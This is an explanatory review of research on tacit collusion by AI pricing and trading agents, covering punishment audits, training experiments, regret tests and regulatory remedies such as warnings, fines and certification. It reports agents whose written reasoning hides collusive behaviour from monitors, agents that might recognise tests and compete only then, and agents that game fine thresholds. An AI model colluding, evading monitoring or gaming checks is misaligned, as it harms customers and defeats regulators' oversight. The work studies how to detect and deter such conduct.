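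Agents told to collude usually responded detectably to cheating. Tran and Yu told Qwen3-8B pricing agents to hold the monopoly price and to answer any cut with one period at the competitive price. These agents lowered their prices by 1.72 for each unit that a rival cut, which made cutting unprofitable. Traders with similar instructions also responded clearly when they could see each other's orders. When they saw only the total order flow, noise kept triggering punishments when nobody had cheated, and their response to real cheating was too weak to distinguish from zero.

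### What small models learned from their training partners

Tran and Yu used the audit to study what language models learn from reinforcement learning. They trained open models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, mostly Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest. Each market lasted 16 periods. The reward for each action included later profits, so a model could learn that a costly punishment eventually pays off.

In self-play, where a model trains against copies of itself, the agents learned fixed rules that ignored their rivals. In the trading market, Qwen3-0.6B learned to order exactly the asset's value when s was 1 or 2. At s = 2, its index was 1.18 and its profit was 15% above the competitive level. But it traded the same amount when it was alone, and a version trained without regard to future profits learned the same rule. In the pricing duopoly, it learned to charge its cost plus 0.50.

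The second training partner always copied the agent's last price, a strategy known as tit-for-tat. Undercutting this partner wins customers for only one period, so the agent learned to keep its price near the monopoly level. It had no chance to learn how to respond to a price cut, because this partner never cut first.

The third partner was a cheater that charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10% to 25% in about half of the periods. The agent could have stopped the cheating for ten periods by starting a costly price war. Instead, it learned to charge whatever its partner had charged last, in effect playing tit-for-tat itself. This was immediately profitable because the cheater went back to the monopoly price in the next period whether or not the agent responded.

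Tran and Yu then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself and forced one of the two to cut its price by 10%. The table shows the first training run for each partner. The last column gives the cheating firm's gain over nine periods, as a multiple of one period's competitive profit.

| Training partner | Price index | Profit relative to competition | Rival's response to the cut | Gain from cutting |
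|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of itself | 0.06 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.17 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| Cheater | 1.16 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

Whether trained with tit-for-tat or the cheater, both firms in a pair charged 2.00, twice their cost, in nearly every period. The two pairs therefore can't be told apart by their prices and profits, or by a statistical analysis of how one firm's price follows the other's, because the prices hardly ever move. But the agents trained with tit-for-tat would have let a rival undercut them indefinitely, while those trained with the cheater made undercutting unprofitable. When Tran and Yu put one agent of each kind in the same market, the audit correctly showed that only the agent trained with the cheater responded to a price cut.

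The self-play result also shows why the audit needs a baseline. Cutting the price lost money there even though no rival responded, because the price was already close to the competitive level.

### Matching deters only large cuts

The cheater-trained pair enforces its high price only weakly. The demand formula shows why. When both firms charge 2.00, each earns 33.3 per period. Suppose one firm cuts its price for one period and then returns to 2.00, just as its rival matches the cut:

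| Size of cut | New price | Gain in the first period | Loss in the second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.90 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| 10% | 1.80 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| 20% | 1.60 | 9.4 | 19.0 |

A 5% cut is profitable even though the rival matches it. A price of 2.00 is above the monopoly price of 1.92, so a small cut moves the market towards a price that raises the two firms' combined profit. A 20% cut loses about twice as much as it gains. A 10% cut is close to breaking even, and if the firms keep taking turns making it, it loses money only when the discount factor is above 0.91.

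This also helps explain why the result varied between training runs. Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B against the cheater nine times, with different random draws. In seven runs, the copies kept their prices high and matched a 10% cut in full. The cut lost money in four of those seven, though in two of the four the loss was small. In the remaining two of the nine runs, the copies drove each other's prices down to cost or below. Four out of nine is compatible with a true rate from 14% to 79%. Larger Qwen3 models and a small Llama model enforced a high price in three of nine runs.

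The agents learned to match prices because it was a good way to exploit a cheater, though they were never rewarded for protecting a cartel. Price matching also supported high prices when two copies of an agent competed. A company that sells one trained pricing agent to competing firms could therefore create an enforced cartel without training the agent to form one.

### The price war they never tried

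A price war would have been a stronger deterrent, and against the cheater it would have earned the agent about 5% more than matching. No language model learned this strategy unaided. Tran and Yu traced this to a lack of attempts. In each of the nine runs, the agent answered the cheater about 40,000 times but started a price war only 5 to 23 times, so training had very few examples to reinforce.

The agents found matching more easily than price wars because the prompt shows the rival's last price but not the price needed for a war. To test how readily the agents copy a displayed number, Tran and Yu added to the prompt a reference price of 1.34, which is low enough for a price war. Of 19 trained versions of Qwen3-0.6B, 16 then opened at exactly 1.34 in at least 97% of their markets. Since no rival had cut its price yet, they were not using the low price as punishment.

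Tran and Yu also forced the agent to start a price war in one of every ten answers to the cheater and trained it on the results. In all four runs, the agent went on to start wars in 30% to 58% of its unforced answers. But only one run produced copies that started a war in response to a 10% cut from the price where they normally settled. Copies from the other runs started wars mainly in situations like those in training, such as after a cut from the monopoly price or early in a session.

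Q-learners try every available price at random, so they don't depend on a model's existing habits. Against the same cheater, they learned to use price wars in 49 of 50 runs but needed about 30 times as much experience. These results concern how particular training methods explore, so they don't rule out language models learning to punish.

### Q-learners punish in one market and not the other

In the pricing duopoly, two Q-learners that had trained together punished a price cut. One period after one firm was forced to cut its price, its rival lowered its own price by 1.30 for each unit of the cut, and the firm that had cut lost money. This agrees with the original 2020 study by Calvano et al.

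In the main trading test, the Q-learners' collusion index was 0.86, close to a cartel's, but they didn't punish cheating. When one trader placed a larger order, the other didn't react, and the cheater's profit rose by 23% of a period's competitive profit. Q-learners that ignored the future traded even less, with an index of 1.24, although they had no reason to fear punishment. The restraint disappeared when Tran and Yu let the programs learn what the orders they hadn't chosen would have earned. That points to the learning bias described by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, in which traders abandon large orders after unlucky losses.

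Dou and his co-authors also found that Q-learners can develop threats when there is little noise. The audit partly supports this. In a low-noise market, the rival traded more aggressively after a deviation, but not enough to make the deviation unprofitable.

### Which prompted models punish?

Tran and Yu audited nine prompted pricing agents and judged that only one, GPT-5.2, punished price cuts. Under their own prompt, open models reached price indexes from 0.26 to 2.02. A tenfold change of currency moved six of the seven indexes they measured, so those prices partly reflected the models' habits with numbers. Only Qwen3-32B answered a rival's price cut with a larger cut than a firm maximising its current profit would make. A version told to ignore the future did the same, so concern for later profits can't explain this.

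Given the instructions that Fish and colleagues used and set to high reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 matched a 10% price cut in full. Its response was 1.01, compared with 0.37 for a firm maximising current profit. A version told that only the current period counted did not match the cut in full. The difference suggests that GPT-5.2 took future profits into account, and it is the strongest evidence so far that a prompted language model enforces high prices.

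These eight sessions are much weaker evidence that GPT-5.2 reliably forms cartels. Only two reached cartel-like prices. One settled above the monopoly price, one had unequal prices, two settled low, and in two the prices were still falling when the session ended after 100 periods. Average profit was 1.14 times the competitive level, a difference that chance could explain. The effect of a price cut on the cheating firm's profit was too noisy to show whether cutting was profitable, so the finding of collusion depends on the size of the rival's response. Tran and Yu tested the two cartel-like sessions again, but they chose them after seeing the results.

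The audit found no punishment among prompted traders. Tran and Yu ran 140 tests on traders that had not been told to punish, including some they had trained. Two of the tests showed a significant response, about as many as chance would produce. But in 116 of the tests, the traders saw only the total order flow, and even traders told to punish had barely responded under that condition. The other 24 tests are more useful because the traders could see each other's orders. None of these showed a significant response, although a typical one could have detected a reaction less than a fifth as strong as that of the traders told to punish.

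### What this means for the evidence on GPT-4

Fish and colleagues saw signs of reward and punishment in a regression of GPT-4 agents' prices. When a rival's previous price was one unit higher, an agent's price was higher by about 0.10 at most. The agents also tended to stay near their own previous price, with coefficients of 0.484 under the profit prompt and 0.280 under the undercutting prompt, so the researchers inferred that a reward or punishment would fade gradually over several periods.

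A firm that maximises only its current profit, with no interest in punishment, can produce the same pattern and would follow its rival's price even more closely. Tran and Yu confirmed the problem with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. When they told it to care only about the current period, its price still rose by 0.21 for each one-unit rise in its rival's. The regression results are therefore compatible with punishment but can't establish it.

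The experiment with replaced plans is stronger. A warning about price wars made GPT-4 agents charge more, which is evidence of deterrence. But a cartel also needs someone who would carry out the threat, and Fish and colleagues measured only the next price of the agent whose plan they had changed. The tit-for-tat-trained agents show that restraint can exist without anyone to enforce it. Fish and colleagues can reset a market to any earlier period, so they could use the same method to test for enforcement by forcing a price cut and letting the market run on.

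Tran and Yu did not audit GPT-4, so they haven't shown that it failed to punish. Their criticism also doesn't affect the finding that prices were too high, which is all that Fish and colleagues' broader definition of collusion requires.

An agent's written reasoning does not reliably predict its behavior. In Tran and Yu's pricing tests, open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their replies but never retaliated.

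### What the audit can miss

The audit forces a deviation for only one period, so an agent that tolerates a single price cut but punishes repeated ones would seem harmless. Tran and Yu also tried larger deviations, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

The results on training come from small models, and most training designs had only a few runs. The only closed models Tran and Yu audited were OpenAI's, and of these they tested only GPT-5.2 in the pricing game. They can't tell whether its behaviour comes from the model or from the notes the set-up lets it keep. Larger models or longer training might produce punishments that did not appear in these experiments.

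The test also needs a market that researchers can copy. When they ran open models on their own computers, agents in two untouched copies gave identical answers 94% to 98% of the time. With models available only through OpenAI's service, agents did so 23% to 45% of the time. The lower agreement makes small responses harder to detect but doesn't bias the result. To test an agent that already sets prices for a real firm, an auditor would have to build a replica of its market or compare markets in which one firm cut its price with similar markets in which it didn't.

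### Looking for profits that a seller passed up

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, doubt that simulated tests can establish how a pricing algorithm behaves in real use. A real market produces far more combinations of data than anyone can simulate, and a developer could hide the conditions under which an algorithm colludes, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during emissions tests. They propose a test that uses records of the algorithm's actual operation.

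The test measures regret, the extra profit a firm would have earned with different prices if everything else had stayed the same. Suppose both firms in the standard duopoly charge the monopoly price of 1.925. Each earns 33.7 per period but could have earned 41.2 by charging 1.66, so each firm's regret is 7.5 per period. If both charge the competitive price, neither could have earned more, so regret is zero.

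Hartline and colleagues use a stricter version called calibrated regret. For each price the seller used, the test checks whether another price would have earned more in the same periods. If a seller alternates between two prices, each is tested separately, so a good choice in some periods can't offset a poor one in others. An algorithm passes if its calibrated regret becomes small as data accumulates.

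The test examines one seller at a time and doesn't require its rivals' records. Sellers can respond to shared information and still pass. For example, hotels in a business district could all charge more on weekdays, when demand is higher.

A regulator may not know a seller's costs. In the duopoly, a price of 1.925 would be the best reply to a rival charging 1.925 if the firm's cost were about 1.53. A firm whose real cost is 1 could therefore charge this monopoly price and pass the test unless the regulator could rule out a cost as high as 1.53. Hartline and colleagues, who call a pass "plausible non-collusion", accept this gap and a similar one for sellers that ignore information that would have led them to lower prices. A follow-up, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), found in experiments that a regulator with very limited knowledge of a seller's cost may fail to detect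 prices above the competitive level.

The original test also required an algorithm to have some chance of trying every possible price, so that the records would show what other prices earned. The follow-up removes this requirement by using a pessimistic measure of regret, which lets the regulator test algorithms that avoid obviously bad prices.

A regret test and Tran and Yu's audit measure different things. If the regulator knew their costs, the tit-for-tat-trained agents would fail a regret test, because each could have earned more by undercutting, even though neither would have punished the other for it. An agent that overcharges through poor reasoning would fail too. This makes the test less useful for proving collusion in the strict sense, but a regulator concerned with harm to customers may see it as an advantage, since customers pay the high price either way.

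### Three tests in an electricity market

Sometimes prices are high because of the market's structure. In an electricity market, a power line with limited capacity can leave one area dependent on a few nearby plants, which can then charge more without colluding. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, tried to distinguish this kind of market power from tacit collusion. Their bidders were reinforcement-learning programs, not language models.

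Four power plants sold electricity across a network with seven locations. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou trained the bidders in 18 versions of the market, with different levels of demand, differences in cost and limits on the power lines. Markups over competitive prices were much higher when the line limits applied. The researchers then chose three of these high-price markets for closer study.

The first test forces one plant to maximise its immediate profit and checks whether the others lower their bids, reducing its profit, and later return to their old bids. The second retrains the bidders with little memory and almost no concern for future profit, which should make collusion harder to learn. The third lets each plant in turn switch to its most profitable bid. If the outcome was collusive, the first plants to switch should gain initially but end up worse off once the others have adapted.

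The researchers judged that two of the three markets, both with low demand, met all three criteria. The third, with medium demand, met none, and they attribute its high prices to the network. The comparison supports their main point that a markup alone isn't enough to identify its cause.

The evidence of collusion in the other two markets is weaker. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou expected shortsighted bidders to bid lower, but their bids were not consistently lower in any of the markets. The researchers counted the second test as support because these bidders no longer reacted to a forced deviation. However, bidders without memory can't react to a rival's earlier move, whether their usual reaction is a punishment or an ordinary adjustment to lower prices. Comparing the bidders with Tran and Yu's baseline, a firm that maximises current profit, would help distinguish punishment from ordinary adjustment.

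The third test has a similar weakness. It shows that undercutting is profitable at first and that everyone earns less once rivals compete, but this is also true of the tit-for-tat-trained agents that never punish. Only the first of the three tests directly measures how a rival responds to cheating. The other two can make an innocent explanation less likely, but they can't show whether that response is stronger than ordinary competition would produce.

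## What can market operators and regulators do about collusion between agents?

Competition law mostly targets agreements between firms, but two agents can keep prices high without agreeing to. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU covers agreements and "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination. Neither provision prohibits a firm from watching a rival's prices and adjusting its own.

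*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Mila, IBM and elsewhere, notes that tacit collusion is largely legal in the major economies, although it can harm customers as much as an open cartel. The usual justification is that people rarely manage to collude without talking. The classic exception is a petrol station that copies the price across the street. The justification weakens if software makes tacit collusion easy in markets with many sellers.

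### What the law can reach

The economist Joseph Harrington argued in 2018 that pricing programs that learn to collude on their own don't break American antitrust law, and he proposed ways to change this. The position paper takes two enforcement methods from his work: examining an algorithm's internals to work out what it does, and testing how it behaves in simulated markets. Legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke have warned that people can use algorithms to coordinate, but that algorithms can also coordinate by themselves, in which case there may be no agreement for a court to find.

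Authorities have had more success with shared software and data. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents, and according to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* the settlement targeted the use of competitors' nonpublic information. This theory would not cover two LLM agents that see only public prices. The Federal Trade Commission's case against Amazon is closer to that situation, because it concerns one company's own pricing algorithms, which allegedly led competitors to raise prices. California's Assembly Bill 325, passed in 2025, protects plaintiffs who allege collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy. This protection is more useful against firms that have hidden an agreement than against firms whose agents never made one.

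Some argue that existing law is flexible enough, because courts already infer coordination from market structure and price patterns, and regulators could judge a firm's conduct by its effects instead of its intent. The position paper counters that prices can be high for innocent reasons, so enforcement based on effects alone would either miss collusion or punish lawful conduct. The electricity market in which limited power lines raised prices supports this argument.

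The gap may be wider for trading agents. EU market-abuse rules prohibit insider dealing and market manipulation, but two traders who obtained their information lawfully and place small orders independently of each other aren't clearly doing either.

### Telling agents not to collude

Telling agents not to collude is the easiest remedy to apply, but its effect depends on why prices are high. Agents may be enforcing a cartel, following a habit such as charging cost plus 0.50, or misreading the market. The instruction directly addresses only the first of these.

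*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* tested such instructions in the standard duopoly, using a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1. Each version had 20 runs of 300 periods, and prices started near the competitive level of 1.47.

| Instruction | Average price | Profit index |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| Maximise profit; behaviour will be monitored | 1.62 | 0.28 |
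| Maximise profit; behaviour and thoughts will be monitored | 1.57 | 0.28 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | 1.90 | 0.19 |
| The same, with a definition of a cartel | 2.07 | 0.01 |
| Maximise demand | 1.84 | 0.03 |

Under the ban on collusion, customers paid more and sellers earned less, so a regulator who looked only at profits would wrongly think that the ban had worked. The last row suggests why it didn't. Agents told to maximise demand charged more than agents told to maximise profit, even though a lower price always sells more in this market. This model seems to have misjudged how price affects sales, and a model that can't lower its price to sell more won't reliably compete just because a prompt tells it to. The researchers report that similar prompts worked better with GPT-5.4.

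A more capable model can also overreact to an instruction to avoid collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, such an instruction moved the prices of two patient GPT-5-mini sellers from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it. They charged 1.04 for a product that cost them 1. At that price, the demand formula implies that each would earn about 2 per period, compared with 22 under competition. Few firms would choose such a prompt, and the researchers doubt that regulators could check whether a firm was using it.

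The same model reacted differently in a market where firms choose quantities. *Institutional AI* tested a written constitution that banned collusion and market division in the two-product market of Lin and colleagues. The researchers graded each run from 0 to 4 by how much more the firms specialised in different products than they would in the one-round equilibrium. The constitution raised GPT-5 Mini's average grade from 2.93 to 3.60 and lowered Grok-4 Fast's from 3.20 to 2.40. Across six combinations of models, with 90 runs per condition, the share of runs with the worst grade fell only from 50% to 44%, which chance could explain.

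### Making high prices less profitable

Garra compared a warning with two stronger remedies. Two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices in the standard duopoly for 300 periods, using either the profit prompt or the undercutting prompt of Fish and colleagues. The warning told them that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might impose penalties. One stronger remedy deducted a penalty from the agents' profits without telling them the penalty rule. The other added a third seller that set its price at random. Each combination of prompt and remedy had seven runs, and the table shows results from the last 50 periods.

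| Remedy | Price, profit prompt | Price index, profit prompt | Price, undercutting prompt | Price index, undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 1.40 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 1.45 | −0.04 |
| Penalty | 1.51 | 0.08 | 1.43 | −0.09 |
| Random seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | 1.29 | −0.57 |

With the profit prompt and no remedy, all seven markets ended with prices above the competitive level. Six did so with the warning, three with the penalty and none with the random seller. With the undercutting prompt, prices were slightly higher under the warning and the penalty than without a remedy, but chance could explain such small differences.

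The ranking of the remedies is provisional. The published significance tests compare the two prompts under each remedy, not the remedies with one another. The difference between the prompts was no longer significant under any remedy, but with seven runs a real difference could easily go undetected.

The penalty is based on Harrington's 2005 model of cartels that risk detection. In that model, damages that grow with the overcharge lower the cartel's long-run price, but a fixed fine alone doesn't change it. Garra's program calculates each firm's overcharge by multiplying its sales by the difference between its price and the competitive price. It adds 15% of the overcharge to a running total that shrinks by 10% per period. It then multiplies the total by a probability of detection and subtracts the result from the firm's profit. The probability starts at 2% and rises when prices have recently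 increased or when their average over 25 periods is more than a fifth of the way to the monopoly price.

If both firms charged the monopoly price, the penalty would be about 16 per period and leave each with 17, less than the 22 they would earn by competing. But if both charged 1.65, the penalty would be only about 2, and each would keep about 27. The rule therefore removes the incentive for a full cartel but not for a moderate one. The agents settled well below 1.65, so they probably learned from their reduced profits to avoid high prices but did not find the most profitable price. Two firms that could enforce a price of 1.65 might keep it despite the penalty. The rule also depends on the competitive price, which a real regulator would have to estimate.

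Only the random seller seems to have clearly reduced talk of price wars in the agents' plans. Garra reports that all three remedies did so, from 1,610 sentences to 503 with the warning, 670 with the penalty and 160 with the random seller. But the first figure appears to cover 42 markets and the others 14 each, so the averages per market would be about 38 sentences without a remedy, 36 with the warning, 48 with the penalty and 11 with the random seller.

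### Fines that agents can see coming

*Institutional AI* also tested published rules with automatic enforcement. A program checked for signs of market division, such as each firm dominating one product, and for firms changing their output in step. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension, for example of five rounds. Firms could earn credits towards smaller fines by returning to more competitive patterns. Every round, each firm received a notice of its status and how to recover.

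To deter a firm that cares only about profit, the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size must be at least the extra profit from collusion. In Lin and colleagues' market, a perfect division of the products raises a firm's profit from 1,444 to 1,800 per round, a gain of 356. A 35% fine costs the firm 630, so on a simple one-round calculation, the chance of a fine must be at least 57%. A 75% fine costs 1,350, which lowers the required chance to 26%.

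The share of runs with the worst grade fell from 50% to 5.6%, and the average grade improved in all six combinations of models. The rules corrected firms more than they deterred them, since 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one enforcement action. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, but only 12 suspensions.

These fines can change behaviour even if no one knows whether the firms were enforcing a cartel or had stopped considering the other product. But the grade uses the same kinds of statistics that triggered the fines, and specialisation doesn't always harm customers. A firm could avoid a fine by making more of its expensive product while still restricting total output. *Institutional AI* acknowledges that agents might learn to satisfy fixed thresholds in this way. Prices and customers' gains would show more directly whether the rules helped.

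Fines had much less effect in the standard duopoly when another copy of the 7-billion-parameter model set them. Prices fell only from 1.67 to 1.64, and the profit index from 0.44 to 0.39. These fines were usually a few percent of profits, whereas the first fine in *Institutional AI* took more than a third. The smaller fines may explain the weaker effect, but the models and markets also differed.

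### Changing the market instead of the agents

The random seller in Garra's experiment lowered prices the most, but much of this was ordinary competition. It charged between 1.43 and 1.52, which lowered the competitive price for the two LLM sellers to 1.39 and their best cartel price to 1.56. Even with perfect collusion, they would have charged much less than the original monopoly price of 1.93. A new seller therefore limits the harm from high prices, whether they come from a cartel, a habit or a misreading, but a regulator can't easily create one in a real market. Both LLM sellers also ended up charging less than the new competitive price, and prices that low are not a sensible target for a regulator.

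A platform could take the less drastic step of steering customers towards cheaper sellers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* cites work by Johnson and others showing that this can destabilise collusion between pricing algorithms. Steering increases the reward for undercutting, so it suits a market in which sellers notice and pursue such rewards. It would do little about a seller that charges the same markup whatever happens.

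Limiting firms' access to competitors' data and using a greater variety of algorithms may also disrupt coordination, but this data can include information about customers. Rental records, for example, reveal both competitors' prices and what tenants are willing to pay. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* cites a theoretical result that limiting firms' access to data about their customers can leave those customers worse off.

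### The proposal to certify agents

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes requiring firms to show that a reasoning agent competes before they let it make market decisions. Its argument for testing behaviour is based on an experiment with steering, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity while it writes.

The researchers found the pattern by returning ten completed markets to each of their 300 periods and running them forward ten times from each period. They picked the 50 steps that most raised expected profits and the 50 that most lowered them, then compared the model's internal activity between the two groups as it reasoned at those steps. Steering towards competition brought the average price to 1.49 and the profit index to 0.01, while steering the other way raised the index to 0.78.

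This change did not show in the written reasoning. A model that read the reasoning estimated the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% however strongly the researchers steered, and none of the seven models in a larger panel tracked the change in behaviour. The researchers conclude that neither a firm's prompt nor an agent's reasoning can reliably reveal an intention to collude.

The experiment shows that an agent's written reasoning can fail to match its prices, but steering is an artificial way to produce that mismatch. Openly instructing agents to collude changed what they wrote, and GPT-4's prices changed when Fish and colleagues replaced its plans. Written reasoning may therefore still help investigators, even if a lack of suspicious remarks doesn't rule out collusion.

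Under the proposal, examiners would keep the test markets off the public internet and replace them often. They would measure both prices and profits. To pass, an agent would have to price near the competitive equilibrium. Low profits alone would not be enough, because an agent can also lose money by overcharging. Examiners would test each agent against copies of itself and against rivals known to compete or collude. The certificate would apply to one fixed prompt template, and a firm that added instructions or retrained the model would lose it.

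### Prompts, new models and cost

The fixed template is a response to how easily wording changes prices. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that automatically optimizing agents' prompts led to stable tacit collusion, which carried over to markets the agents hadn't seen. A firm that tuned its prompt for profit could therefore end up with a collusive agent without asking for one. The optimized prompts describe the strategies in readable language, so they could give an investigator some evidence.

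But besides the template, an agent reads its notes and market history, which change every period. Bichler and colleagues roughly halved the price index by summarising the history or hiding rivals' prices, so a useful certificate would have to specify the data as well as the instructions. With a more detailed certificate, a business would have to apply for a new one more often.

A new model version raises the same problem. The position paper considers narrow certificates for a particular product and region, and broad ones that cover a model across uses. Steering worked at other price scales, with three sellers, and in Qwen3 models, which gives some hope for broad certificates. It was less effective when only some sellers used it, and it did not fully carry over to very small models. Because steering is easy to apply, the researchers also warn that a certified version must be hard to reverse.

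Simulations can be cheap to run. Garra's experiments cost roughly $100 in total, but those in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* took over 2,000 hours of computing. Building test markets that resemble each real one and keeping them secret would probably cost more than running the simulations.

An agent might also recognise a test and compete only while it lasts. The position paper suggests examining the model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised the test, then steering it to act as if it were in real use. This requires access to the model's weights, which companies that sell closed models may not want to give examiners.

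Some critics object that certification would hold machines to a stricter standard than human managers, who may lawfully follow a rival's price. The researchers answer that the law tolerates tacit collusion because it is difficult for people, and that it isn't difficult for AI agents. Their experiments support this only in part, because they found high prices but didn't test whether agents punish price cuts. Tran and Yu found such punishment in only one of nine prompted pricing agents. The case for certification is therefore stronger as protection against high prices in general than as a response to cartels enforced by punishment.

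A price test can also pass an agent for the wrong reason. An agent that always charges its cost plus 0.50 looks competitive in the standard duopoly, but with five sellers its price index would be about 0.24 if every seller charged that price. Examiners could expose the fixed markup by varying the number of sellers, and could look for enforcement with an audit like Tran and Yu's.
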